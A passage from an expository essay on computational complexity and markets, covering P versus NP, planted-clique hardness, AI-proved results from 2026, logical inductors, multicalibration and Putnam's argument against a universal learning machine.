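steps, for some constant c. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for large enough formulas the algorithm beats any method that takes 2 to the power of a fixed fraction of n. But if c is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the expression is larger than 2ⁿ for every n between 16 and 65,536. In that range, trying every setting would be quicker.

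Practical solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, which records the cause of each dead end to avoid repeating it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. For a trader with a particular formula to solve, the quality of these solvers matters more than the answer to P versus NP.

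### P versus NP in December 2026

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. His co-blogger Bill Gasarch gives the usual reasons for believing P ≠ NP in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The first is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability without finding one. The second, which Gasarch finds more compelling, is that such an algorithm would also quickly solve every other problem in NP. The second reason also strengthens the first, because tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to satisfiability, so anyone who has failed to find a fast algorithm for one of them has also failed to find one for the rest.

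The lack of a proof is weak evidence against P ≠ NP, because researchers know why many kinds of proof can't work. If every program could consult an oracle, a black box that answers one type of question in a single step, P would equal NP with some oracles but not with others. An argument that would work equally well with any oracle therefore can't settle the question, as Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). The natural-proofs barrier also affects arguments that look for an easily checked property that most functions have but easily computed functions lack. Such an argument would break the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography, so it can't succeed if those functions are secure.

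On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s. It concerns the permanent of an n × n table of numbers. To compute the permanent, one picks an entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiplies them together, and adds up the products for all n! ways of picking. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products, and it takes only polynomially many additions and multiplications. Anthropic proved that the permanent takes at least

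2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero, which is more than any polynomial. The bound is still far below the cost of the best known method, which is about 2ⁿ. With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, a table with 1,000 rows would need at least 3 million operations, although the table itself has a million entries.

This directly affects betting markets. When traders bet on which positions a horse will finish in, Hanson's market maker weights each finishing order by a product of one number per horse. The sum of these weights over all n! orders is a permanent. So even if P = NP, no market maker can compute the exact sum from those numbers with polynomially many additions and multiplications. But computer scientists have been able to approximate it in randomized polynomial time since the early 2000s.

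VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, such as inspect individual digits. Fortnow gives an example of the difference in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Satisfiability is NP-complete, but its algebraic counterpart, deciding whether a sequence of additions and multiplications ever gives anything but zero, is easy to solve reliably by plugging in random numbers. Even a direct translation of VP ≠ VNP into ordinary computing would be about counting problems, and it would be weaker than the standard conjecture that NP problems need more than polynomial-size circuits.

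Experts disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Fortnow doesn't expect one in his lifetime "by man or machine" because nobody has a good approach. A commenter on his post replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote on November 25 that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off. OpenAI had just proved that multiplying n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected such a lower bound to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

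They disagree about the proof, but both believe that P ≠ NP, so they don't disagree about the limits that depend on it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson reports that his confidence in P ≠ NP was 97% before the new 3-SAT algorithm, 95% after it, and 96% after VP ≠ VNP.

### Hidden cliques and dense subgraphs

A proof of P ≠ NP would not show that tampered CDOs are hard to detect, because detection must be hard on average, not just in the worst case. The best-studied problem of this type is planted clique. It starts with a random network of n points, in which each pair is linked with probability 1/2. A clique is planted by choosing k points at random and linking them all to one another. The task is to tell the result from an unaltered random network, or to find the k points.

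Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, set out what is known:

| Size of the hidden clique | With a million points | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 log₂ n | Below 40 | Impossible, because chance alone produces cliques this large |
| Well above 2 log₂ n but far below √n | Between 40 and 1,000, but close to neither | Exhaustive search works, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm |
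| At least a fixed fraction of √n | Several hundred or more | Polynomial time |

Counting links shows where √n comes from. In a network of a million points, the number of links has a standard deviation of about 350,000. A clique of 2,000 points adds about a million links, which is easy to notice. A clique of 100 adds about 2,500, which is too few to distinguish from random variation.

Better algorithms have lowered the detectable size as a fraction of √n, but no polynomial-time algorithm has improved on the √n scale itself since the 1990s. The previous record for a method that takes about n² steps, roughly the time needed to read the network, was 0.61√n. Kunisky and Mao reach 0.33√n in the time it takes to multiply two n × n matrices, now known to be about n^2.25. An older technique can halve the detectable size repeatedly, but each halving multiplies the running time by about n. Getting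 from √n down to n^0.4 would take 0.1 × log₂ n halvings, a number that grows with n, so the total time is not polynomial.

Researchers have also proved that several broad classes of algorithm fail in the open range. One class is low-degree tests, which compute a polynomial from the presence or absence of each link. Counting links is a test of degree 1, and counting triangles is one of degree 3. Tests of degree around log n can imitate most known fast methods for such problems. Li (2026), in *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, notes that for cliques in the open range, low-degree tests fail until their degree reaches about (log n)². This is consistent with the best known algorithms, which take about n^(log n) steps, or very roughly 10¹²⁰ for a million points.

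Another class, the sum-of-squares method, replaces yes-or-no choices with numerical constraints. Adding constraints makes it more powerful but slower. The proofs that it fails stop just short of √n, leaving a narrow part of the open range uncovered.

These theorems hold however clever the searcher is, but an algorithm outside the classes they cover could still succeed. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, can find some hidden parity rules that no low-degree test can detect, if the data contain no errors. Theorists therefore conjectured only that problems resistant to low-degree tests are also hard for algorithms that tolerate noise. Li reports that others have since found counterexamples even to this conjecture, but he still considers the tests a valuable guide.

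The thresholds for dense subgraphs are similar. Huleihel (2026), in *Recovery of Planted Subgraphs*, studies networks in which pairs of points inside the hidden pattern are linked with probability p and all other pairs with a lower probability q. Suppose the pattern is a block of k points, and p and q stay fixed as the number of points in the network, n, grows. Locating the block exactly is impossible if k is below a certain multiple of log n, and that multiple is larger when p and q are close together. Above that size, unlimited computing power is enough to locate the block, but low-degree methods fail when k is far below √n. Fast methods work when k is far above √n.

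Detecting a block can be much easier than locating it. Suppose a network of a million points contains a block of about 16,000 in which the chance of a link is 51.6% instead of 50%. The block adds about 2 million links, more than five standard deviations of the total, so counting the links is enough to detect it. For blocks that scale this way, finding the members seems to take more than polynomial time, if low-degree tests are a reliable guide. Arora and colleagues found a similar result for markets after defaults, where a buyer could tell that someone had added links but could not find the trap.

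The support for the CDO assumption is only indirect. Reductions show that planted dense subgraph is at least as hard as planted clique in many cases, including some where links become rarer as the network grows. But the thresholds above are for ordinary networks, and a CDO network has two sides of different sizes. The thresholds are also of little use for small markets, because with 1,000 points the formulas give an open range of only about 20 to 32 points.

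Cryptographers have started to rely on planted clique too. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases a public-key encryption scheme partly on it. The paper's version of the conjecture allows an algorithm to tell correctly whether a network is planted up to two-thirds of the time, when half the networks are planted. A test that accurate would be useful to a CDO buyer, so Arora and colleagues need the stronger assumption that no fast test does noticeably better than guessing.

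### When approximation is hard too

Traders can often use an approximate answer, so it matters which approximations are hard to compute. Much of the theory on this depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026 as part of a release that resolved 372 open problems.

A unique game is a list of variables and rules. Each rule connects two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, you can easily find a solution by choosing a value for one variable and following the rules from there. The conjecture was that the problem becomes hard when even a few rules have to be broken. For example, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the rules can hold from games in which at most 1% can, provided each variable has enough possible values. The proof listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) translates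 3-SAT formulas into such games.

As Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), it follows that many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does. One is Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so as to separate as many linked pairs as possible. A fast algorithm from the 1990s gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

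OpenAI's results also apply to the auctioneer who takes bets such as "horse A beats horse B". They show that it is NP-hard to estimate, within any fixed factor, the minimum number of points one must remove from a network of arrows to break all its loops. Replacing each point with an arrow turns this into the problem of estimating the minimum number of the auctioneer's bets that must lose. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can always estimate that number even to within a factor of 100.

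But the new results are about worst cases, and some approximations are still easy, such as the rounding method for knapsack.

### Assumptions that failed

Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that researchers were unlikely to disprove the Unique Games Conjecture or the strong exponential-time hypothesis soon. By 2026, AI had proved the conjecture and refuted the hypothesis.

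The ordinary exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) was that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm refuted both this hypothesis and the strong version. Anthropic published its own refutation, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (John Cook, 2026) describes a simpler one that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass found with extensive help from ChatGPT. None of the market proofs above uses the hypothesis, but it was a common reason for expecting NP-hard problems to take exponential time.

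Two more of Gasarch's favorite assumptions failed in the same month. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, which Anthropic reduced to n^1.9992. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps, which Anthropic reduced to n^2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any overhead.

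The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't speed up every NP-complete problem. Translating subset sum into 3-SAT, for instance, adds so many variables that the advantage disappears. The separate subset sum algorithm in OpenAI's collection takes about 2^(0.49n) steps for a list of n numbers, compared with 2^(0.5n) for the classic method of splitting the list in half and matching sums between the halves. At a billion steps a second, and ignoring constant factors, this cuts the time for 100 numbers from 13 days to about a week. For 200 numbers, it would still take about 10 trillion years.

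On November 30, Anthropic announced a more surprising result, a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. In one such problem, called learning with errors, an attacker has to recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations that each contain a small error. The encryption standards use equations with a repeating algebraic structure, which keeps the keys short. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that practical attacks had mostly ignored this structure. Anthropic's algorithm exploits it and takes n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent, where n measures the size of the structure.

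The algorithm is not a practical threat because it needs a large quantum computer and gives an advantage only when n is far larger than the 256 to 1,024 used in the standards. In an update quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson adds that the running time grows exponentially with another parameter, the rank. The unstructured version of the problem still seems hard even for quantum computers. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson recalls asking why the standards didn't use that version and accept longer keys, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him.

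### What a failed search is worth now

In 2026, AI systems found several fast algorithms within two months, for problems that experts had studied for years. Decades without a fast algorithm are therefore weaker evidence of hardness than they were when only humans were looking. Expert opinion was also a poor guide on matrix multiplication, where Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. Unsuccessful searches by AI would be better evidence of hardness, and there are already some. *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, and that none of its October results brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

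Some of the assumptions behind the market results would be harder to refute than others. The three running-time assumptions that failed in October were precise, so small algorithmic improvements were enough to refute them. Refuting P ≠ NP would take a far larger improvement. Fortnow points out that even subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows, and the new algorithm is far slower than that.

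The assumption that planted clique is hard has a much smaller margin of safety, because the best algorithms already take only about n^(log n) steps and a moderate improvement could make the problem easy. It also lacks the support that P ≠ NP gets from thousands of equivalent problems. But a random network has no obvious algebraic structure for an algorithm to exploit, and the lattice problems that have withstood attack are the unstructured ones. I trust the limits on pricing options and matching bets considerably more than the claim that nobody can detect tampered CDOs.

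A fast test for planted dense subgraphs might also exist without the public knowing. Aaronson wrote in November that he was virtually certain AI labs were holding back major results in cryptography, though he didn't know exactly what they were. A lab with a secret test for planted dense subgraphs could avoid the tampered CDOs or bet against them, while other buyers would still see nothing wrong with the price.

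## What a bounded agent can achieve

An agent that loses to a rival with a secret algorithm may still be efficient against everyone else. Several theorems show how to build an agent that no member of a given class can keep beating. The class might contain all traders with limited computing time or all statistical tests up to a certain size. These constructions work whether or not P equals NP.

### Traders with short memories

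In the market model of Hasanhodzic and colleagues, a trader with memory m guesses the direction of each price change from the last m changes. In their four-day cycle, two days of memory were worthless and three were enough to profit. Other cycles give a short-memory trader partial success. Suppose the daily changes repeat every seven days in the order −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2. A trader who remembers two days sees this:

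| Last two changes | Changes that followed | Best guess | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 1 | −1, −1, 2 | fall | 2 of 3 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | rise | 2 of 2 |
| 2, −1 | 1 | rise | 1 of 1 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | fall | 1 of 1 |

This trader is right on six days out of seven. Remembering a third or fourth day doesn't help, but a trader who remembers five days can predict the jump of 2 and is right every day.

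The model scores guesses only on whether they are correct, not on the size of the price change. In the first row, guessing "fall" is right two times out of three but earns no money on average, because the three changes add up to zero.

Trading also moves prices in this model. Each guess counts as +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and the new price change is the old one minus the guess. The two-day trader's six correct guesses therefore reduce six of the changes to zero, and its wrong guess increases the jump from 2 to 3. Hasanhodzic and colleagues call this kind of growth a bubble. The five-day trader would have reduced the jump to 1.

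A short-memory trader can even create profits for someone with a longer memory. In another example from the paper, each cycle has two halves, and each half contains a change of size 30. The direction of the last change in each half depends on earlier changes, but the rule is reversed in the second half. A long-memory trader can predict both changes of size 30, but it can't tell the halves apart, so it can't predict the last change in either and scores 2 per cycle.

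The short-memory trader can predict the change of size 30 only in the first half, and its trading reduces that change to 29. A long-memory trader that arrives later can use the difference between 29 and 30 to tell which half it is in, and its score rises to 4. If another long-memory trader had come first, both changes would have dropped to 29 and the score would have stayed at 2.

Whether a market is efficient for a given trader depends partly on who has already traded there. The example assumes that traders act in turn and that the first does not react to the second. Hasanhodzic and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that some popular strategies are updated only once a month. Their model can measure efficiency relative to a class of traders, but it does not include a method for setting prices that achieve it.

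### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives such a method for a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price works as a probability. Every day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the method sets prices, and traders place orders. The traders are programs whose running time on day n is polynomial in n.

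Most statements are still unproven on any given day, so the value of a trader's holdings is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate that value under every way of labelling the statements true or false that is consistent with the theorems proved so far, using the ordinary rules for AND, OR and NOT. A trader exploits the market if its net worth never drops below a fixed floor under any of these labellings but can rise without limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits them.

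For example, a market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would be exploitable. A trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each once the prover had confirmed the statement. Gains from arbitrage also count, even between statements that nobody can ever prove or refute. Suppose a trader pays a total of $5 for ten shares in each of two such statements, and the prover then shows that at least one of them is true. The shares are now worth at least $10.

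*Logical Induction* proves that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, notes that the polynomial-time limit on traders is convenient but not essential. A stricter limit would give a faster but less capable inductor.

### Prices that leave nothing to gain

The algorithm has to set prices that take account of orders which themselves depend on the prices. To make this possible, Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to be continuous, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. For a single trader, the algorithm then looks for prices that the following rule leaves unchanged:

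new price = old price + number of shares the trader would buy at the old price

Sales count as negative purchases, and the rule replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices are left unchanged by the rule. For example, if a trader would buy 0.6 − p shares at price p, the rule leaves a price of 60 cents unchanged because the trader buys nothing at that price. In general, when the rule leaves prices unchanged, the trader can buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so it can't profit from either.

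Without continuity, this could fail. For example, if a statement is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents, a trader who buys at any price below 50 cents and sells at any other price will always win. A continuous trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between it does neither.

To deal with all polynomial-time traders at once, the algorithm puts them in a numbered list and combines their orders into one fund. Trader k with a budget of b dollars gets a weight of 2^−(k+b). Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the whole fund can gain almost nothing, with limits so small that the fund's total gain stays below $1 forever. The budgets and weights ensure that all the other traders together can lose the fund at most $2. Trader k's weighted gain therefore can't exceed $3, and its actual gain can't exceed

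3 × 2^(k+b)

dollars. With a budget of $1, the limit is $6,144 for the tenth trader on the list and about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth. That is enough to satisfy the definition, which asks only for a finite limit, but anyone who had to honor these prices could go bankrupt long before they became efficient.

### What holds only in the limit

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists and running it on input n takes 2ⁿ days. A logical inductor eventually learns to give, by day n, a probability near 100% to the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, long before running the program could confirm it. If the distant digits of π look random to every trader with the same running time as the inductor, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

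A logical inductor's current price for a statement also approaches its own forecast of the later price. This resembles weak-form efficiency, since the inductor doesn't forecast a rise or fall in its own prices.

However, all these guarantees allow any finite number of bad prices first, and nobody can compute in general how long the bad prices will last. If one could compute a deadline by which the price of every provable statement had to reach a given level, one could also decide whether any statement was provable. The prover would eventually list any provable statement, and the price of any unprovable one would eventually miss a deadline. Turing's work on the halting problem rules out such a procedure.

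Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" but leave it unspecified, because it depends on how the algorithm orders the traders and the candidate prices. The algorithm finds prices by brute force, and to enforce the budgets it must calculate each trader's worst result over all the labellings that fit the known theorems. An auctioneer matching bets on logical formulas faces the same kind of calculation, which is NP-hard. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, says the theory lacks an upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computing can do and a useful estimate of how much computing a given task needs.

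### From prices to decisions

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, use a similar market to make decisions. Their agent faces a long series of choices, picks one option each time and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It takes advice from programs called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent also makes its own estimate of the reward, and it has to meet two conditions:

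- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between promised and actual rewards in those tests grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment of x, which varies, and a bet that pays 0 or 1 according to some distant binary digit of π. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises x. Another always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, following either hypothesis earns at least what it promises on average, so the agent can't go on rejecting either. Its estimate of its reward must eventually be at least the larger of x and 0.49, and it has to earn that much on average to avoid overestimating.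 The same reasoning with promises closer to ½ shows that the agent learns to take the bet when x is below ½ and the payment when x is above it.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running an auction among the hypotheses before every decision. Each can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The agent follows the advice of the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so those that have lost their wealth can bid again. In the paper's example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n.

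The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, which is about 12 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.012 per round. But the agent can take a very long time to try good advice from a hypothesis far down the list. A hypothesis that hasn't yet won an auction can't bid 0.5 until about round 150,000 if it is fifth on the list, or about round 3 × 10²¹ if it is tenth.

This agent needs little more computing time than the hypotheses do. If every hypothesis takes time at most proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent can run in time g(t) × q(t), where q(t) grows without limit but as slowly as one likes. The agent can't, however, match the hypotheses' time limit. If it could, some hypothesis would have enough time to compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and predict the maximum reward for it. Testing this hypothesis would require choosing the option it recommends, which the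 agent would never do, so the agent would have no grounds for rejecting it.

The theory covers only the immediate reward of each choice and doesn't guarantee the result of any single bet. It also doesn't determine how two such agents will behave towards each other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee by itself. Two firms that set prices this way might therefore end up colluding or competing.

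### Forecasts that pass every test in a class

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, obtained a guarantee that takes effect after a limited number of corrections. They study predictors that give a probability for each case, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. To check a predictor, they compare real outcomes with outcomes simulated from its probabilities. A test A looks at a case and an outcome and either accepts (1) or rejects (0). The predictor passes if, for every test in the chosen class,

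|Pr[A accepts a real outcome] − Pr[A accepts a simulated outcome]| ≤ ε

Each test A corresponds to a trader. Suppose the predictor buys and sells shares that pay $1 if the borrower repays, at a price equal to its predicted probability of repayment. The trader buys a share if A would accept only repayment, sells one if A would accept only default, and otherwise does nothing. The trader's average profit per case equals the difference between the two acceptance probabilities. So if the predictor passes, no trader in the class can earn more than ε per case on average.

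The algorithm starts by predicting 50% for every case. Whenever some test finds a difference Δ larger than ε in either direction, it corrects the prediction p(i) for every case i:

new p(i) = p(i) + (Δ/2) × (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0))

It then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. Suppose half of all borrowers own a home, 80% of those repay, and the predictor gives homeowners a 50% chance of repaying. A test that accepts "homeowner who repaid" accepts 40% of real outcomes but only 25% of simulated ones, so Δ is 0.15. The correction raises the prediction for homeowners to 57.5% and leaves the predictions for other borrowers unchanged. Each further correction closes a quarter of the remaining gap, and after ten corrections the predictor passes this test with ε = 0.01.

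The number of corrections has a limit because each one brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. The average squared distance between them is at most ¼ at the start, since every prediction is 50%. Each correction reduces it by at least ¾ε², so there can be no more than

1/(3ε²)

corrections. That is 33 for ε = 0.1 and 3,333 for ε = 0.01, however many tests there are and however complicated the world is.

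A predictor can pass every efficient test and still be far from the true probabilities. If a contract depends on the factors of a very long number, quoting the average over all possible first digits would pass any test that cannot find the factors. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce a wrong model whose errors no efficient observer can detect.

Finding a failed test can also take far longer than correcting the predictions. The simplest method is to try every test in the class, and if the tests are programs of 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ of them. The limit on corrections shows that a fairly small predictor exists, but not that anyone can find it quickly.

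### Tests that can question the predictor

How large the predictor must be depends on what the tests can see. Let s be the size of the largest test, measured as a logic circuit, and d the length of the description of a case:

| What a test can see | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|
| The case and its outcome | about s/ε² |
| The predicted probability as well | about s/ε² |
| Answers to q further questions put to the predictor | s × q^(O(1/ε²)) |
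| The predictor's whole program | d^(2^(O(1/ε²))), for tests of polynomial size |

Here O(1/ε²) stands for at most a constant times 1/ε².

Passing the tests in the second row is essentially the same as multicalibration, a requirement introduced in 2018. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each group in a chosen collection, such as homeowners, people under 30, and homeowners under 30.

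When tests can make further queries to the predictor, each corrected predictor has to contain copies of the previous one. With ε = 0.1 and two queries per test, 33 corrections could make the predictor roughly 2³³, or 9 billion, times the size of a test. Dwork and colleagues give evidence that such growth is unavoidable in the worst case. If counting cliques in a network is as hard as it seems, no predictor can pass all such tests in time polynomial in the tests' running time and 1/ε.

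The proof uses a sequence of increasingly hard problems. A test can check the predictor's answers to one problem with little computing by querying it on the slightly easier problem before. The first test forces the predictor to solve the easiest problem, the next forces it to solve a harder one, and so on, until it has to solve the hardest problem by itself. A forecaster that answers anyone's questions may therefore need far more computing to be efficient than one that only publishes its forecasts, even if its observers have no more computing power.

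### The cost in data

An agent also needs enough past outcomes to find its errors. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) determines how many, up to logarithmic factors. For each group, it takes the average gap between predictions and outcomes at each predicted value, then adds up these gaps, weighted by how often each value occurs. The error is the largest total for any group. Reducing this error to ε takes about ε⁻³ observations, compared with ε⁻² for calibration without groups and about ε⁻⁷ for the original 2018 method. For an error of 0.1, that is about 1,000 observations, compared with 10 million for the 2018 method.

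The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, the requirement falls back to about ε⁻², although the constant factor can then grow exponentially with the number of groups.

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the result to forecasts of risk. Predicting both a mean and the typical deviation from it takes about ε⁻⁴ observations, and so does predicting a quantile together with the average loss beyond it, a common measure of financial risk. Adding skewness to a forecast of mean and variance raises the figure to ε⁻⁵. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, 20 years of daily data, or about 5,000 observations, would allow errors of roughly these sizes:

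| Forecast | Observations needed | Error with 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One probability, calibrated overall | ε⁻² | 0.014 |
| One probability, calibrated in many groups | ε⁻³ | 0.06 |
| Mean and typical deviation, in many groups | ε⁻⁴ | 0.12 |
| Mean, variance and skewness, in many groups | ε⁻⁵ | 0.18 |

These requirements apply to any learner, however much computing power it has. A superhuman forecaster with the same 5,000 observations and no other knowledge of the market couldn't guarantee much smaller errors.

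Most of this theory concerns a single number or a yes-or-no outcome. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists generative models and forecasts with many possible outcomes among the open problems.

### Computing more than the observers

The three constructions differ greatly in how much computing they need and in how soon they work:

| Agent | Efficient against | Computing needed | When the guarantee applies |
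|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inductor | All polynomial-time traders | More than polynomial time, with no stated limit | In the limit |
| Boundedly rational inductive agent | Hypotheses that take time g(t) | Slightly more than g(t) | In the limit |
| Multicalibrated predictor | Tests up to size s | About s/ε² per forecast, plus the search for failed tests | After at most 1/(3ε²) corrections |

The agent generally has to compute more than the observers it is efficient against. If a logical inductor could set its prices in polynomial time, a trader could work out each price in advance and bet on statements about that price, such as "this statement's price is below 50 cents." If real outcomes follow a rule that one of the tests can compute, a multicalibrated predictor has to reproduce that rule, and it may also have to combine the rules behind many tests.

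The guarantees don't cover observers outside the class. An observer with more computing power than the agent can sometimes simulate it, which leads to questions that every such agent gets wrong.

A bounded agent can also be unable to match an observer who has a secret. Suppose a dealer sells a new factoring contract every day and generates all the primes from one secret 256-bit key. A polynomial-time program that contains the key can price every contract. That program is on the logical inductor's list of traders, so the inductor's prices must eventually stop it from profiting. But if the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, about 2²⁵⁶ others could come first. If the dealer instead picks the primes each day by tossing coins, no program on the list has access to them in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover the dealer.

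## What no bounded agent can achieve

The dealer who tosses coins to pick each day's primes can keep beating a logical inductor. No agent that runs on a computer can be efficient on all questions against all observers, so better design or more speed would not close every such gap. Some proofs of this need no unproven assumption. Others assume that one-way functions exist, and show that even observers with far less computing power than the agent can have an edge over it.

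### A losing sequence for every forecaster

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticized Rudolf Carnap's search for a formula that would measure how strongly evidence supports a prediction. As Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam treated such a formula as a design for a learning machine and argued that no "cleverest possible" one can exist. He wanted a program to be able to calculate the machine's forecasts and the machine to eventually learn any pattern that a program can generate, but no machine can meet both conditions.

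A simple forecaster shows why. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that a price will rise at (rises so far + 1)/(days so far + 2). Suppose the price falls whenever this forecast is above 50% and rises otherwise:

| Day | Forecast of a rise | Outcome | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | rise | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | fall | 33% |
| 3 | 50% | rise | 50% |
| 4 | 60% | fall | 40% |
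| 5 | 50% | rise | 50% |
| 6 | 57% | fall | 43% |

The forecaster never gives the actual outcome more than 50%, although the price simply alternates. A better program would detect the alternation, but one can run that program too and each day pick an outcome it gives 50% or less. The new sequence may look more complicated, but a program can still generate it, because a program generates the forecasts.

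Under the log score, a forecaster that assigns probability p to the actual outcome loses −log₂ p bits. Each outcome in a forecaster's losing sequence is one to which it assigned probability at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit a day. A program that uses the sequence's rule to predict each outcome loses nothing, so after 1,000 days their losses differ by at least 1,000 bits.

Carnap thought some of these patterns didn't matter. One of Putnam's examples was a law that objects in prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider it. Putnam thought scientists could establish such a law, if it were true, by proposing hypotheses and using the first one that fitted the data. Sterkenburg objects that this works only for hypotheses that somebody proposes. A program that proposes hypotheses has a losing sequence, as every other program does.

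Legg (2006) points out in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that the program that generates the losing sequence is the forecaster's program plus a few fixed instructions for reversing the answer, so the sequence is hardly more complicated than the forecaster. To learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate, a forecaster must therefore be at least about n bits long itself. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the argument also applies to forecasters with a time limit.

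Legg also proved that beyond some value of n, probably around 1,000, no proof from a given set of consistent axioms can show that a particular forecaster has this ability. If such a proof existed, a short program could find it and print the forecaster, which would then have a short description after all.

A forecaster with unlimited computing power could average the forecasts of all programs, giving more weight to those that have done well. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that if a program starts with weight w, the average never falls more than −log₂ w bits behind that program. For a weight of 1/1,000, that is about 10 bits, however long the sequence. But no program can calculate this average, because if one could, the average would have a losing sequence too.

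The best-known version, by Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, gives forecasts that a program can approximate ever more closely. Nobody can tell how good the current approximation is, so users must decide when to stop. If a program makes that decision, Putnam's argument applies again.

Mathematical questions are harder still. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider forecasters that give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define such a forecaster's probabilities, so no program can calculate them. Under a weaker standard, based on provability instead of truth, a formula can define probabilities that qualify, but no program can calculate any that do. A logical inductor avoids this problem because it only has to approach the right probabilities over time.

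### Questions about the forecast itself

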